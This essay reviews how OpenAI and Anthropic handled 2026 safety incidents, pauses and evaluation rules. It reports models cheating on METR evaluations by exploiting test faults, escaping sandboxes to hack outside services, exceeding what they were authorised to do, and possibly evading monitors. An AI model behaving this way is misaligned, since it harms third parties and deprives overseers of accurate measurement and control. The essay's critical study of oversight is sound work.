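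OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the Critical rating on 5 November and released it the same day. The company built the model to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a small group of vetted customers received it first and that all approved customers in that tier would follow within weeks. There is a decent case for the release, since OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity and has begun to fix. But a Critical rating once called for a halt, and OpenAI was now selling the dangerous capability itself to vetted buyers.

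### A measurement that depends on what counts as cheating

Astra's rating was based on the model's observed behavior. Other thresholds are harder to measure, and whether a model has reached one can depend on the scoring method, just as a count of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) depends on which adverse events investigators attribute to the drug.

In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In some tasks it exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in one it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

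| Treatment of a task on which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Nearest equivalent in a trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as a failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Blame the side effect on something other than the drug |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Declare the patient not evaluable |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure | Count the side effect as a DLT |

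The highest estimate for the same model on the same tasks is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

METR's standard method of scoring cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much useful work a model can do, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. It makes less sense for a safety threshold. Breaking into the test environment takes skill and is close to the behaviour people worry about, so scoring it as a failure makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer.

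METR said that none of the three numbers was robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which means fully automated AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it was a judgment because the measurement meant to inform it was inconclusive.

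METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI could catch it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. That concern is relevant to Astra, whose clean record in OpenAI's traps could mean that it behaves better or that it recognised the traps. OpenAI credits several changes to its training, and may well be right. Telling the two explanations apart takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

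### Two pauses that followed breaches

Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Astra was not involved. If safeguards turn out not to work as expected, OpenAI's framework only requires the company to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, and doesn't require a halt.

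OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company cut off its most capable models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. The company restored some of this work fairly quickly, under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

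OpenAI's commercial interests mostly favored continuing. It writes of "great cost and delays" to its research, and it puts the computing cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the activity monitored. But a second breach of another company's systems could have harmed OpenAI far more than a two-week delay, so it also had a commercial reason to pause.

This episode led to a proper stopping rule. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. This rule is better than most in the published frameworks because it sets a deadline and calls for a pause if doubt remains. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own post says only that the teams "are expected to pause the activity".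 The difference matters because the protocol at Penn also relied on people to stop. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that by November OpenAI had built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, but someone has to give the order first.

OpenAI replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If the teams had taken another half hour to respond, they could still have stopped the activity more than a day before the breach. OpenAI built the monitoring after it knew what had happened, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be. Still, it suggests that the breach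 was preventable, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A fairer test came on 20 September, 23 days after the largest training run restarted. A research model in training exploited a configuration error, got past the network controls and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

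The 30-minute rule covered only the flagged activity, but OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found several. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these weaknesses let agents escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI therefore found faults during the pause that the August overhaul had missed or left in place, and it might not have found them during a narrower halt.

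OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not tell the public that the pause had ended until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take some effort to exploit.

Outside reviewers could confirm only part of this. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security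 overhaul* (2026). An agreement giving them time to check before training resumed would have been more useful than a report three weeks later.

### The model that OpenAI held back

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company is holding back to gain time for safety work.

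OpenAI gave up a planned release because its own tests found a problem, and this is the best example of restraint in the 2026 record. The decision was probably less expensive than it looks, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Still, a company determined to release the model could have blamed the tests.

It is difficult to say whether a rule required the decision. The framework's standard for safeguards also covers severe harm from a model that acts against instructions, and a model that often did so might fail it. But an outsider couldn't work out how much of this behavior the standard allows, and so couldn't have told OpenAI that it had to stop or objected if it had gone ahead.

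By November, models needed a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI writes that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews the reports for every deployment the framework covers. The newer wording may reflect the larger number of reviews, but it doesn't require the group's involvement, which makes it a weak safeguard when the people running the project want to proceed.

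### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, refers to three such incidents that it had reported a month earlier. The models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities, and a configuration error in an outside test environment gave them internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

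After the first three incidents, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. OODA Loop reports that most of this training had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Gizmodo notes that Anthropic gave no date for resuming the external evaluations. While those are paused, people outside the company learn less about what its next models can do, a drawback that a pause in training doesn't have.

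None of Anthropic's capability thresholds required these steps. The promises to delay that remain in its policy apply only once a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and the company said it paused because of the incidents. It told the news site Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

Anthropic had been spending on security for months. From early April, it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before finishing, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Postponing features that customers would pay for is a sacrifice. The criteria resemble the restart conditions in a trial protocol, and outsiders could judge them if the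 company published them.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", so a stricter rule tied to those checks would not have prevented the incidents. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

### Whether discretion worked

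People who trust the developers' judgment can cite considerable evidence here. Both companies stopped valuable work when no written condition required it. OpenAI's September halt was much wider than its alarm rule required, and it uncovered further faults. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. She thinks slowing down doesn't require a fixed delay, only that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

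The incidents also exposed a gap in the written rules, which set thresholds for what a model can do rather than how it behaves. The models in July caused trouble through their actions, even though OpenAI's assessments of its released models put their cyber ability below Critical. A company that only followed its thresholds might have carried on training. The same argument is often made for judgment in dose escalation, where a doctor may see harm that the protocol's definition of a DLT leaves out.

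The timing of the pauses supports a less favorable view of the companies. OpenAI paused training after its models had hacked other companies, and Anthropic paused after its models had got into other people's systems. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. It had the discretion to do so, or to slow down until it could, but used that discretion only after the breach. Axios noted at the time of the August pause that nothing guarantees either company will give itself enough time in future, when market pressure may be greater.

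OpenAI's later review makes this reading more convincing. Since July the company has gone back through its models' activity, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these incidents may have been trivial, and some may have happened after July. But if a fair number came earlier, the company had plenty of chances to notice a problem and pause before the incident that made the news.

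OpenAI restricted Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra before either model had caused a known outside breach, which fits that reading less well. But both decisions came within about three months of the Hugging Face breach, while journalists and other companies were watching, so they can't show what OpenAI would have done without a recent breach and outside attention.

Announced pauses are also a biased sample, because a company has no reason to publish a post when staff carry on after reviewing an alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could provide the missing cases, because every top-priority alert leads to a decision within a fixed time. A log of those alerts would show how often the teams paused, how often they called the alarm false, and how often they were right. METR or another outside reviewer could check a random sample of the entries against the original records, including alarms that did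 not lead to a pause.
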